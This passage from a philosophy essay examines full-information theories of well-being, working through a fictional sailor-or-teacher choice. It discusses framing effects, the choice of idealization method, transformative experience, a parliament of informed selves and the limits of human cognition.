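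The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of facts. Ten facts can come in 3,628,800 orders. Someone testing one order per second would need exactly six weeks to test them all, and about 77 billion years if there were twenty facts. The earlier method of testing sets of facts doesn't avoid this problem, because it depends on the assumption that having a given set in mind would affect Ruth the same way whatever the order.

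Even if a theorist leaves out the learning and simply supposes that Ruth has all the facts, he still has to say which informed Ruth to consult. The description fits both a Ruth who likes company and a Ruth who likes solitude. Leaving out the history only removes the explanation of how they came to differ.

### Lives saved and dictionaries

These cases are imaginary, but psychologists have shown that real people choose differently when the same options are described in different ways. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the first. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described in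 terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the first.

Each student saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of these students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Of every 100, 72 would choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and at most 22 of those could also choose it when they read about deaths. In 2014 the Many Labs project, a collaboration of psychologists who repeat well-known experiments, ran the problem again with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half the original size, with a standardized difference of 0.60 compared with 1.13.

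Researchers dispute whether the two versions are equivalent. David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, which would make the certain programme more attractive in that version. The effect disappeared when he specified exact numbers, although other researchers still found one after removing the ambiguity. To the extent that Mandel is right, the students lacked information that an informed self would have.

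Christopher Hsee's 1996 experiment tested whether people value things differently when they can compare them. He asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, an average of 27 dollars against 19. When each person saw only one, the order reversed, with average offers of 24 dollars for the smaller dictionary and 20 for the larger. The second Many Labs project, published in 2018, tested the same idea with gifts on more than 7,000 people. People who read about a 45-dollar scarf, which was expensive for a scarf, judged the giver more generous than did people who read about a 55-dollar coat, which was cheap for a coat. The effect was slightly larger than in Hsee's own study of these gifts. Since each person read about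 only one gift, this confirms the effect when people judge options separately but doesn't test whether it reverses when they see both.

Hsee's result threatens full-information accounts much less than Tversky and Kahneman's does. People who saw only one dictionary could easily tell whether its cover was torn, but they probably had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot. Seeing the other dictionary supplied that information. An informed self would know how large dictionaries usually are, so she might give the same verdict whether she considered the two dictionaries together or separately.

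Still, comparing options side by side isn't always the better method. If Ruth compares a cabin of 6 square metres with one of 7, the extra metre may seem important, although after a week in either she might never think about it. Sidgwick's chooser compares every course open to her, but she will live with only one. Comparing the cabins shows Ruth which is larger, but it may mislead her about how much the difference would matter to her.

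Acquaintance doesn't necessarily remove the effect of a description either. In *Goodness*, Geurts describes a study by Levin in which people rated ground beef more highly when it was labeled "75% lean" than when it was labeled "25% fat". Levin and Gaeth later found that tasting the beef reduced this difference, as Sobel's trust in acquaintance would suggest, but didn't eliminate it.

Each participant in these experiments saw only one description, or saw one before tasting anything. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary preferences depend on presentation, but weaker evidence about the preferences of an informed self who sees every description, knows which ones are equivalent, and has read the research on framing.

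### Choosing how to idealize

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a more general reason to expect that reasonable ways of improving a person could lead to different results. He first imagines a creature whose final aims are written in an identifiable part of its mind. We could give this creature more knowledge, check each time that its aims hadn't changed, and reject any method of informing it that altered them. But we would hardly need to idealize the creature to find out what it valued, because we could read its aims directly.

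He assumes people have no such list. Their beliefs, tastes, loyalties and habits are tangled together, and the theorist hopes that idealizing people will produce a definite set of values. The theorist therefore can't pick the method that preserves Ruth's real values, since he defines those as whatever the right method produces. He also can't pick the method that best detects her good, since, as Enoch stressed, a subjectivist has nothing independent to detect.

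Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. Her informed self will think the novel opened her eyes if she has read it, and will think of it as brainwashing if she hasn't. Brandt requires information to work through its content, but this doesn't exclude the novel, which may convert people because of what it is about. Knowing in advance that the novel would convert her doesn't settle whether the woman should want her informed self to read it.

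Perhaps the theorist could let her own attitudes decide and use the method she trusts. She may trust what she thinks after a quiet weekend more than what she thinks at the end of a stirring book. Carlsmith has several objections. She may be as undecided about methods as she is about everything else. Even if she isn't, her opinion about methods is only one of her attitudes, and it is unclear why it should overrule the others. If the method she trusts would end her love for her friends, she might reasonably give up the method. And if her present opinion is final, she can't be wrong about which method to use, although people do seem to make such mistakes.

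The theorist could instead ask which method Ruth would trust if she were informed, but then he needs to know which informed self to ask. The one who likes company may approve of having heard about the crew first, because that led her to care about something she now values. The one who likes solitude may approve of the opposite order for the same reason. Each method gets the approval of the self it produces so easily that this approval is no reason to prefer either one.

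Carlsmith adds that followers of Hume should have expected this. They hold that facts alone can't determine what a person should want for its own sake, or how she should settle a conflict between two such things. If that is true of the facts she has now, it is hard to see why having all of them would change that.

Ruth's informed selves might still agree. Carlsmith allows that the various methods might converge, and for some people and some questions they very probably do. But he argues that the theory doesn't guarantee this, and that where the methods don't converge, the theorist has nothing further to appeal to.

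### Every presentation together

The natural reply to Velleman is to require all the representations instead of choosing one. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind this reply, a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in all our possible lives and the distinct points of view we would have in living them. From there, Ruth would have the chart, the recording and both films before her at once, with none coming first, and she would see that "a quarter go deaf" and "three quarters don't" are the same statistic.

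This probably eliminates many framing effects. A shopper who has read both labels on the beef knows that they are equivalent, and she can disregard whichever one is influencing her. But people sometimes react differently to two descriptions even when they know the descriptions are equivalent. In 1984 Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who had seen both versions of the disease problem often still wanted to avoid the gamble when they thought about lives saved and to take it when they thought about lives lost. They also wanted to be consistent and knew that they had to change one of their answers, but they couldn't tell which one from the equivalence of the descriptions.

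Emphasis may also change the result. If Ruth sees ten films about deaf sailors and thirty about sailors who can hear, the proportions match the records. But each man's deafness can be accurately described in any number of ways: what he can no longer hear at a concert, how well he now sleeps in a noisy port, what his wife has to repeat. We can't balance the sad descriptions against the cheerful ones by including them all, because there is no end to either kind. To give each the weight it deserves, we would need to know how much it matters.

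Carlsmith's argument applies here too. Even if Ruth has every presentation in mind, she still has to have some taste or other for company. The two versions of her in the table could both take the bird's-eye point of view, and both would see that a different order would have given them the opposite taste. That might make each a little less confident, but neither would have discovered that the other's taste was right.

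### Preferences that survive every presentation

A more modest reply is to count only preferences that stay the same however the facts reach the person. The sea is then better for Ruth than teaching if she would prefer it under every reasonable presentation, and teaching is better if she would prefer teaching under every one. If her preference changes with the presentation, neither is better.

This gives the right answer in the easy cases. The woman with the glass of bleach will not want to drink it once she learns what it is, whether from a label, a chemist or a film, and whether before or after she hears the weather forecast. If Ruth cares much more about breathing than about the sea, the news about the solvent will presumably keep her ashore wherever it comes in the list. Carlsmith similarly concedes that few if any of the people he could plausibly become would devote themselves to eating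 bricks, even if they disagree about much else, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now.

The requirement of unanimity seems too strict, however. Suppose ten facts bear on Ruth's choice, and she would prefer the sea in all but one of the 3,628,800 possible orders and teaching in the remaining one. Unanimity then implies that the sea isn't better for her. The theorist might settle for a large majority, but the size of a majority depends on how he divides up the facts. In the example of the crew and the teacher, whichever fact comes first decides the outcome, so one order favours the sea and the other favours teaching. Suppose he splits the fact about the teacher into two, one about weekday evenings and one about weekends, and either would still give Ruth a taste for solitude if it came first. Three facts have six orders, and the fact about the crew comes first in only two of them. Teaching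 now wins by four to two, although the information is the same.

He also has to say which presentations are reasonable. If he allows every accurate one, he has to include the novel that produces egoists, and very few of the altruist's preferences will be unanimous. If he excludes the novel, he needs a reason that isn't just a preference for altruists. Carlsmith's problem of choosing a method thus becomes the problem of choosing a list of methods. This problem is less severe, because the choice doesn't matter when all the plausible lists give the same result.

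Shemmer suggests a different filter, which tests each desire instead of counting presentations. He imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the information permitted but did not require. The informed self would like his actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so merely on learning this. Shemmer concludes that the informed self may want the actual self to have a desire only if it would be rational for the actual self to adopt it on learning that the informed self wanted this. At a minimum, someone the actual self could reasonably trust must be able to understand the justification.

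This filter would exclude a taste that depends on the order of the facts. Ruth's informed self can't justify a love of company by explaining that she happened to hear about the crew first. But the filter would also exclude many preferences that don't depend on order. Shemmer considers a person who has eaten only chocolate ice cream and whose informed self, having tried both, prefers vanilla. Tasting vanilla caused that preference without justifying it, so unless vanilla serves something the actual person already wants, the adviser has no grounds for recommending it. Shemmer argues that the adviser can't appeal to the person's desire for pleasure and say that vanilla would give her more, because the theory is supposed to explain what pleasure and well-being are in terms of desire and can't take them for granted.

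That reply may be too strict, since a person can want to enjoy her food without having a theory of enjoyment. But if we accept it, information can correct only our choice of means, as Hubin thought, and Shemmer himself concludes that the resulting notion falls short of what we ordinarily mean by well-being. The reply also doesn't help Ruth, because without the tastes she would pick up from the two facts, her desires for the sea and for teaching are equally strong, at 5 each.

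### Questions without a single answer

The remaining reply is to accept that some questions about a person's good have no single answer. Shemmer objects that full-information theorists can't give this reply, because they offer only a procedure, with no list or direct description of good things. If the procedure has no definite outcome, they haven't told us what well-being is. Shemmer does allow that several different things may be good for the same person, and he doesn't expect the theory to choose among them.

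The objection is convincing if the procedure hardly ever gives a definite result, but less so if the gaps are limited. The word "bald" is useful even though some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Likewise, a theory gives Ruth some guidance if it implies that she should not drink bleach and should stay away from the solvent, even if it doesn't rank the sea against teaching.

This gap does not mean that the two careers are exactly equally good for Ruth. If they were, the slightest improvement in one would make it better. Suppose the shipping company raises the pay, which adds half a point to her desire for the sea in either order. If she hears about the crew first, the sea leads by 6.5 to 4. If she hears about the teacher first, teaching still leads by 6 to 4.5. The presentations still disagree, so the careers were not equally good. The gap closes only when the raise adds more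 than 2 points, because the sea then wins in both orders. This seems true to life, since a small bonus rarely settles the matter for people who can't decide between two very different careers.

Of the three replies, this one fits best with Carlsmith's argument, because it concedes that the methods can lead to different results. He suggests that a person whose possible selves disagree can treat them as advisers, but has to decide for herself how far to follow any of them. In deciding, she partly determines what her values are, rather than only discovering them. So if Ruth chose the career that one of her informed selves prefers, the other could not accuse her of a mistake. This reply also gives up some of what the theory promised, since the informed self was supposed to have an authority that the actual Ruth's choice lacked.

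Many objectivists would accept that neither career is better for Ruth, so this conclusion is no special problem for the subjectivist. He has more trouble when the question seems to have an obvious answer. Suppose that one accurate, orderly presentation of the facts would leave Ruth's informed self indifferent to whether the actual Ruth suffered terrible pain next year, while every other would leave her anxious to prevent it. If the subjectivist counts all these presentations and requires them to agree, he has to say that there is no fact about whether the pain would be bad for her. He can hope that human psychology rules out such a case. If it doesn't, he must either accept that conclusion or exclude the presentation that leaves her indifferent, and he can't exclude it on the ground that pain is bad for people.

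## Can one mind know what each of its possible lives would be like?

Ruth's informed self would need to know what life at sea and life as a teacher are like, even if a theorist could settle the order in which she learns the facts. Sidgwick, Lewis and Sobel all ask for this, but it is not obvious that anyone could know this about every life open to her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that nobody could, and called the full-information approach "unworkable".

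Fifteen years later, in his reply to Enoch, Sobel defended idealization because it is supposed to give a person an accurate forecast of each option. This made his earlier problem more serious, since he accepted that the defence fails for any idealization that can't give such a forecast. He still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available, but he didn't claim to have solved the problem.

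### What a report leaves out

Telling Ruth about both lives might not be enough to inform her, as a thought experiment by Frank Jackson suggests. Mary has learned every physical fact about colour while living in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Philosophers disagree about what she has gained that her books hadn't given her. In a 1988 paper, Lewis argued that she learns no new fact but acquires new abilities, such as being able to imagine red and recognize it.

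Descriptions work well enough when the listener has had similar experiences. If Ruth once worked nights in a hospital, she can learn a good deal about the night watches from hearing that they are like a quiet ward, only colder. But perhaps nothing in her past resembles being weeks from land with the same twelve people. She may then fail to grasp the things about that life that would make her want it or dread it.

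People don't always need acquaintance to compare two lives. Ruth has never been seriously burned, but she can reasonably prefer a voyage on which the boiler doesn't explode. Sobel needs only the weaker claim that there are some lives people can't evaluate without having experienced them. Full-information theorists want to say what makes any life good for anyone, so they need an answer for those lives too.

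### One life after another

Suppose Ruth's informed self lives through her possible lives in turn, starting with thirty years at sea, then thirty years of teaching. We can set aside how long this would take and what kind of memory it would require. In the serial version of the model, she remembers each life as she begins the next, so her life at sea will have changed her before she starts her life as a teacher.

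Sobel's example is the first kiss. Someone might want to know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, but she can experience only one of them as a first kiss. By the twentieth, she knows what to expect and can't experience it as she would if she had never kissed anyone. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) gives a similar case. If a man lives through 1963 in each of his possible lives, the news of John F. Kennedy's assassination will shock his informed self only once, because in every later life he will already know about it.

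Ruth's informed self would likewise enter her first classroom after thirty years of storms and difficult shipmates, so a noisy class that would frighten the actual Ruth might not frighten her at all. Reversing the order would distort her impression of life at sea instead, because she would board her first ship as a veteran teacher. She gets an accurate impression only of whichever life comes first.

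She could try to correct for this by working out how nervous a beginner would have been. But then she would be estimating what a first lesson is like for a beginner, and living through the lesson was supposed to make estimating unnecessary. The correction is hardest for lives whose character depends on what the person hasn't done. If Ruth stays in her home town all her life, she may love it partly because it is the only place she has ever known. An informed self who remembers forty ports can't love it in that way. Murphy quotes Sobel's general conclusion that the limitations removed from the informed self play a fundamental part in shaping our capacity to value things as we do.

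### Forgetting each life

Sobel also considers an amnesia model. As crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser summarize it on LessWrong, the informed self lives one life, loses all memory of it, lives the next, and continues until she has lived them all. She then regains every memory and makes her judgement. Campbell compares the process to a series of dreams that each seem real while they last and that the dreamer recalls vividly on waking.

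Because she forgets her other lives while living each one, every first kiss is the first she knows of. But she judges the lives only at the end, when her memories return, and remembering a life may be very different from living it. Suppose that as a teacher she was overjoyed when a boy who had struggled for two years read a page aloud. At the end, she remembers this along with hurricanes, other marriages and several hundred other careers, and she may no longer see why one page mattered so much. She did see why while she was teaching, but she couldn't compare teaching with anything else then.

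Campbell's remedy is to give the agent a perfect memory of how each moment felt at the time, whatever she thought of it later. This prevents mistakes about how a moment felt, but it doesn't help when someone remembers a feeling accurately and no longer shares it. A woman may recall exactly how desperately she wanted to win a sack race when she was eight, and not care at all about winning it now. Her memory is accurate, but she can't tell from it how much the race should count.

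The remedy is enough for Campbell's purpose, which is to rank lives by how satisfying they feel from the inside. The informed self only has to notice that the eight-year-old's joy was greater than some other joy. But Campbell warns that the informed self might not *want* the most satisfying life for her actual self. If the most satisfying life open to someone were a serial killer's, we would hope his informed self would reject it. A full-information account depends on what the informed self would want, so Campbell has defended a different theory, one closer to Bentham's.

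Sobel also worries that the process in the amnesia model might drive the informed self mad. She would remember children who, in most of her other lives, were never born, and she might remember dying hundreds of times. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane. But crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out that anyone enough like Ruth to set the standard for Ruth's good might break down, in which case no suitable judge exists. This is a guess about psychology. Nobody has any evidence about how a person would react to recovering memories of a thousand lives, so it is also hard to be confident that she would cope. Sobel adds that even a sane judge might think her actual self's life so limited that she would be better off dead.

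### Who is comparing the lives?

Rosati (1995) raised a separate difficulty that doesn't depend on how the informed self gets her information and that perfect memory wouldn't remove. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, explains it by contrasting lives with flavours of ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change anyone's tastes. But choosing between a life spent attending sympathetically to other people and one of "resolute obtuseness" will either develop certain sensibilities in a person or stifle them. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already the right sort of person for it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change like a chameleon, and might have no personality of her own that could prefer one to the other.

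Ruth's two careers may also call for different characters. Suppose teaching best suits someone who forms deep attachments to one place and the same few families, and the sea best suits someone who finds parting easy. An adviser who forms deep attachments would suffer every time the ship left port and would miss much of what a sailor enjoys. An adviser who finds parting easy would see little value in staying at one school for thirty years. If the adviser can take on either character, she will presumably prefer whichever career suits the character she has at the time. It is unclear what she would prefer when she has neither.

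Giving her Ruth's present character would settle the matter, but at a price. Ruth's character suits some lives better than others, so her adviser would fail to appreciate some of the lives she is comparing, and the theory requires her to appreciate them all. (Rosati also argues that an adviser who cares about different things may have no authority over Ruth, but that is a further objection.)

Campbell replies that the informed self does have a perspective. She has experienced each of her lives, and she can compare them as anyone compares two meals. Campbell considers an obtuse informed self who becomes obtuse again each time he leaves a life, and suggests that living through so many points of view would gradually make him less obtuse. That may be true, but it doesn't help if the informed self is meant to have the obtuse man's character. In the same way, living through thousands of callous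 lives might gradually make an informed self less sympathetic.

Campbell concedes that nobody could, at the same moment, fully appreciate both a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. He answers that people can compare chocolate and strawberry without tasting both at once. The analogy is unconvincing because the judge changes between the two lives. People taste both flavors with the same palate, but someone who appreciates the sadist's life and then the philanthropist's has cared about opposite things. She can say which of them felt more pleasure, but which life she *wants* depends on what she cares about when she chooses.

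Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown that such an adviser is impossible. He thinks she can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Some real people seem to manage a small version of the task. A woman who teaches for ten years and then sails for ten has lived both lives, yet she still has a character and can usually say which life she prefers. Mill's competent judges were people of this sort. But their testimony is hard to interpret. If the former teacher now prefers sailing, she may have compared the two lives well, or her years at sea may simply have changed her tastes.

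It matters a good deal whether the adviser is strictly impossible or only beyond human psychology. On the standard account of conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and Lewis developed, a sentence of the form "if this were so, that would be so" is true whenever its first part is impossible. If no being could appreciate all of Ruth's lives, it would be true that such a being would want her to teach, and also true that it would want her never to teach. The theory would then imply that everything is good for her. Norlin is right that Rosati hasn't shown that the adviser is strictly impossible.

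If the adviser is possible but not human, the theorist faces a problem that Velleman raised against Brandt, in a passage that Campbell quotes. A person can't know everything, so her mind would have to be altered to make that possible, and many different alterations might work. One might make a sailor's ease at parting part of Ruth's settled character, while another might give her a teacher's attachments. Both altered Ruths could appreciate every life, but they might want different things. The theorist has to say which alteration counts, and can't choose it on the grounds that it leads to the better life.

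### Transformative experience

L. A. Paul moved the problem from imaginary judges to real decisions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could have learned only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she fundamentally cares about. A transformative experience does both. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* is falling in love, which often changes which people and activities a person prefers and what she plans to do with her life. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. She also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all say they would never go back, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires.

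In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) distinguish two difficulties for someone who wants to choose rationally. If part of an outcome's value lies in an experience she has never had, she can't make a well-supported prediction of that value. And if she expects the choice to change her preferences, she doesn't know whether to follow only her current preferences or to give weight to the later ones as well.

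Suppose Ruth tries to calculate as she did with the ship's route. She needs a number for how much she wants life at sea, but she has none because she doesn't know what that life is like. Even if she could find out what numbers she would give after living each life, she might discover that after ten years at sea she would rate life at sea 9 and teaching 3, while after ten years in the classroom she would rate life at sea 4 and teaching 8. She would still have to decide which set of numbers to use.

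Paul's cases show that a single unfamiliar experience can be enough to raise both difficulties. Sobel and Rosati had already described them, but the theorists they criticized could reply that the trouble came from demanding that one mind survey every possible life. Paul's cases also connect the two earlier arguments, because the same experience both informs the person and changes her. A theorist who hopes to give Ruth the information first and then check whether her character has survived may find that the two steps can't be separated. For instance, Ruth learns what it is like to love a particular child, which is part of what she learns about being a mother, by coming to love the child.

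Paul suggests that a person can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who she will become. This might help Ruth decide, since she may well want to find out how life at sea would change her. But a full-information theorist can't use it to determine whether that life would be good for her, because her wish to find out doesn't depend on what she would find.

One promising response is that people can predict how they will react to something unfamiliar without knowing what it is like. Zimmerman (2020) uses a statistical model of learning to describe how someone could reasonably do this by combining her past experience and present preferences with her understanding of how the world is organized. Ruth has never been to sea, but she knows how she felt on long camping trips and what kind of person tends to love sailing. She might conclude that she has a 70 per cent chance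 of enjoying it. This makes progress on the first of the difficulties that Sebo and Paul describe, but not on the second. Even if Ruth could predict perfectly that going to sea would make her prefer the sea, she still wouldn't know whether to go by that later preference.

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen responds that in choices about how to live, what an experience is like matters much less than a valuable relationship or an achievement, which a person can often foresee without knowing how it will feel. Ruth can learn that sailors on her line rarely keep their friends ashore, and that teachers in her town stay close to former pupils for decades. Kauppinen, unlike a subjectivist, can say that friendship is good for her whether or not she would want it when informed. A subjectivist can still make limited use of his point. If Ruth already cares about keeping her friends, facts about friendship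 bear on her choice even if nobody can tell her how a night watch feels. But if life at sea would end that concern, the subjectivist, unlike Kauppinen, again has to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

### Imagining the lives instead of living them

Lewis asked for accurate imagination but didn't require anyone to live all the lives they imagine. His 1988 paper suggests how this could be possible. If knowing what an experience is like consists in having certain abilities, then experience is the usual way to acquire them but perhaps not the only one. Lewis allowed that a sufficiently precise operation on the brain could in principle give someone the abilities without the experience. Ruth's informed self could then imagine a first kiss perfectly without ever having kissed anyone.

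This is a better answer to Sobel than the amnesia model. The informed self has no memories of dead children or past shipwrecks, so the threat to her sanity is smaller. She can also imagine being less informed than she is. People rereading a novel can follow a character's fear as she opens a door, even though they know that nobody is behind it. Similarly, an informed self might imagine a nervous first lesson even though she knows how the next thirty years of teaching would go.

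But the theory requires the informed self's own desires to respond, and imagining a feeling doesn't guarantee that. A reader can imagine a miser's joy in counting his money without wanting any of it. If Ruth's informed self imagines a sailor's love of departure in this detached way, she keeps a stable character from which to choose, but that love doesn't affect her choice. If she imagines it so fully that she begins to love departure herself, Rosati's problem returns, because imagining the other life just as fully would make her love staying put.

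The theorist could accept the detached version and say that whatever doesn't move an accurate imaginer isn't good for her. This seems right for some lives, since Ruth needn't feel a sadist's cravings to reject his life. But it seems hasty for others. Someone who has never cared for children may imagine parenthood accurately, feel no wish for it, and still be very glad later that she became a parent. Neither her earlier indifference nor her later gladness is enough to show whether parenthood was better for her.

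### Two or three lives at a time

A more modest proposal doesn't require the informed self to survey every life. Ruth has two job offers, and her informed self could compare just those. A theorist who wants a complete ranking could still build it from small comparisons. Campbell's informed self compares her possible lives in pairs, as many times as she likes. The more satisfying life in each pair gets two points and the other gets none. If she can't tell which is more satisfying, each gets one.

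The scoring can handle near ties. Suppose she can't tell whether life X is more satisfying than Y, or Y than Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, which is probably the correct order. She also compares only two lives at a time, so she never has to keep hundreds in mind, which reduces the risk of madness.

It helps less with the other difficulties. The first-kiss problem arises with only two lives, because one of the two kisses must come second unless she forgets the other. Rosati's argument also requires only two lives, as Ruth's case shows.

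Small comparisons can create a new problem when they concern preference instead of satisfaction, because living through the sea and teaching leaves Ruth a slightly different judge than living through the sea and running a bakery. Suppose that her informed self prefers the sea to teaching, the bakery to the sea, and teaching to the bakery. If a win scores 2 and a tie scores 1, each life scores 2. Now add a second bakery so like the first that she can't separate them. The sea still scores 2, from its win over teaching. Each bakery scores 3, from beating the sea and tying with the other bakery. Teaching beats both bakeries and scores 4, so it comes first, although she prefers the sea whenever she compares the two directly.

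Campbell can say that a circle like this must contain a mistake, because each life satisfies the agent to some definite degree however she ranks them. A theorist who defines the better life as the one she would prefer must explain which of the three judges to believe before he can say the same.

### A parliament of informed selves

If no single self can know every life from the inside, perhaps several selves could do so together. In their LessWrong post, crazy88 and Muehlhauser adapt Nick Bostrom's model of an imaginary parliament whose members represent different views. In their adaptation, the members are versions of one person, developed from different times in her life and along different paths. They vote on what the actual person should want, and they can trade votes, so a member who cares a lot about one question may give way on another.

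Ruth's parliament might contain one version of her who has spent thirty years at sea and another who has spent them in the classroom. Each has lived only one life, so each experienced her first kiss as a first kiss. No member has to forget anything, recall a thousand lives at once, or combine a sailor's character with a teacher's. The parliament therefore avoids Sobel's objections to the amnesia model and much of Rosati's difficulty.

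The parliament also offers an answer to an objection that crazy88 and Muehlhauser call "too many voices". Sobel pointed out that people's outlooks change as they age, so the informed version of Ruth at twenty may give different advice from the informed version at fifty. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and he thought the versions were unlikely to all agree. A vote would at least produce a single result.

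The paper concedes that no member can compare her own life with all the others. The sailor has lived at sea but knows teaching only from descriptions, so she may vote for the sea because she doesn't know what she is missing. The teacher may vote for the classroom for the same reason. They could describe their lives to each other before the vote, but if Sobel is right, descriptions can't convey what some lives are like.

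Members may also vote against their own lives. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows that if he marries he will prefer being single, and that if he stays single he will prefer being married. In a parliament of his married and single selves, each would vote for the other's life, and the result would be a tie.

Counting how strongly they feel might break such ties, but it requires a common scale. Suppose the sailor gives the sea 9 points and teaching 4, while the teacher gives teaching 8 and the sea 5. The sea wins by 14 to 12. But if each of the teacher's points really stands for twice as much feeling as one of the sailor's, her scores should be 16 and 10, and teaching wins by 20 to 19. Crazy88 and Muehlhauser recognize this as the familiar problem of comparing different people's well-being, except that the comparison is between versions of one person.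 Trading votes avoids adding up the scores, but the bargain the members reach depends on how many votes each member is given.

The result also depends on who sits in the parliament. If three shipping companies would each hire Ruth and only one school would, a parliament with a member for each job would have three sailors and one teacher. Selecting members at random from all her possible lives might be worse, because if most of those lives would drive her insane, insane members could decide the vote.

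They don't regard these faults as fatal, because they offer the parliament as a way of finding out what is good for a person, without claiming that its vote makes anything good, and an imperfect method can still be useful. If Ruth learned that nine out of ten of her informed selves wanted her to teach, she might reasonably think she knew more about her own good, just as she might trust a panel of doctors who had each seen only some of her tests.

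A full-information theorist can't treat the parliament's vote only as evidence, because he still has to say what it is evidence of, and his original answer was the wish of a single self who knew every life. If he says the vote determines what is good for Ruth, he can no longer call the members mistaken when they misjudge lives they haven't lived. The teacher might vote against the sea only because no description had conveyed what it was like. If hers was the deciding vote, her ignorance would help to make teaching better for Ruth.

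## Would modest enhancements be enough, or is a far more capable mind needed?

Theorists often give the informed self whatever powers it needs. In *Moral Realism*, Railton's adviser has "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers", so Railton never has to ask how much the adviser can remember or picture. R. M. Hare's archangel, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), has superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses.

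Hare imagined an archangel to explain moral thinking. The archangel immediately grasps any situation and the consequences of everything he might do in it, so he needs no rules of thumb. People lack the time and self-control to think this way, and Hare thought they usually do better to follow sound general rules. Hare also held that nobody fully grasps what another person wants without coming to want, just as strongly, the same thing for himself if he were in that person's place.

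Railton's adviser is Ruth with greater powers, but the archangel isn't a version of anyone, and the weaknesses he lacks include partiality to himself and his friends. Ruth's attachment to her home town is also a partiality, so if her enhancement removed it as a weakness, she would lose one of her main reasons to teach.

It would be simpler to give Ruth only a better memory, a free month and some expert advice. Whether that would be enough depends on what she lacks. She has to store the facts, keep many of them in mind at once, draw conclusions from them, and imagine experiences and respond to them with feeling.

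### Storage, attention and inference

Human memory is unreliable as well as limited. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a 1932 experiment in which Frederic Bartlett had British readers retell a story from Canadian Aboriginal folklore. Over time they left out more details, and many of them replaced its canoes with boats. Learning some facts can also make others harder to recall. In 1999 Macrae and MacLeod gave people 20 facts about a fictional island. Those who practised ten of them later remembered the other ten less well than people who had practised none.

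Ruth could solve most of this problem by keeping records. Paper or disks can hold a complete file on both jobs, so she doesn't need a superhuman memory. But Brandt and Lewis require the facts, or the experience, to be present to her mind, and storing facts in a file doesn't meet that requirement.

Attention is a much tighter limit. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work by Nelson Cowan suggests the limit may be as low as four. People get around this by grouping items. Ruth can treat cold, tedium and broken sleep as one item, "the night watches", but she may then no longer be picturing the tedium.

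Brandt advised getting the outcomes and their probabilities as vividly and equally in view as possible (quoted in Piper's *Brandt's Instrumentalism*), but he accepted that a finite mind will still fall short of ideal rationality. So even his shorter list of available facts is too long for anyone to keep in view.

Writing things down also helps here. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin advised Joseph Priestley to write down the reasons for and against a decision over several days, because they don't all come to mind at once, and then to strike out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides. Ruth could work through forty facts this way, a few at a time.

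Franklin's method doesn't help with facts that matter only in combination. Ruth would give no weight to either of the two facts about her childhood Fridays on its own, so she would leave both off her list. A friend who knew her well might notice the connection, and she could then think about the two facts together, since anyone can keep two facts in mind. But if her desire would change only when she had ten separate facts in mind at once, she couldn't keep them all in mind even if the friend told her how they were connected.

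Some inferences would take too long for any mind to complete. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out how hard it would be to check even a small set of beliefs for consistency. If someone has 140 independent beliefs, they can be true or false in 2^140 combinations, or about 1.4 × 10^42. An extremely fast computer would need 20 billion years to go through them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy wrongly calls these combinations "pairs" of beliefs. There are only 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 pairs, and a person checking one a minute without a break would finish in about a week.

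Checking beliefs in pairs won't catch every inconsistency, though. Ruth might believe that she will sail in November, that anyone who sails in November is away at Christmas, and that she will be at home at Christmas. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three.

Cherniak's figure is for someone who tries every combination, which Ruth can often avoid. If her 140 beliefs fall into 14 unrelated groups of ten, each group has 1,024 combinations, for a total of 14,336. A computer could check those in an instant, and most of the conclusions that matter to her choice need even less work. She can find out with a pencil whether two years at sea will clear her debts. But she can divide her beliefs this way only if she knows that the groups are unrelated.

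### Imagination and emotional range

Without help, Ruth can imagine a life fairly well if it resembles one she has known. She could get better at imagining a sailor's life by spending a week aboard a ship or talking to sailors. People who have had an experience can help her even if they tell her only how much they enjoyed it. In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a particular man. The women predicted more accurately when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they saw his photograph and read his profile.

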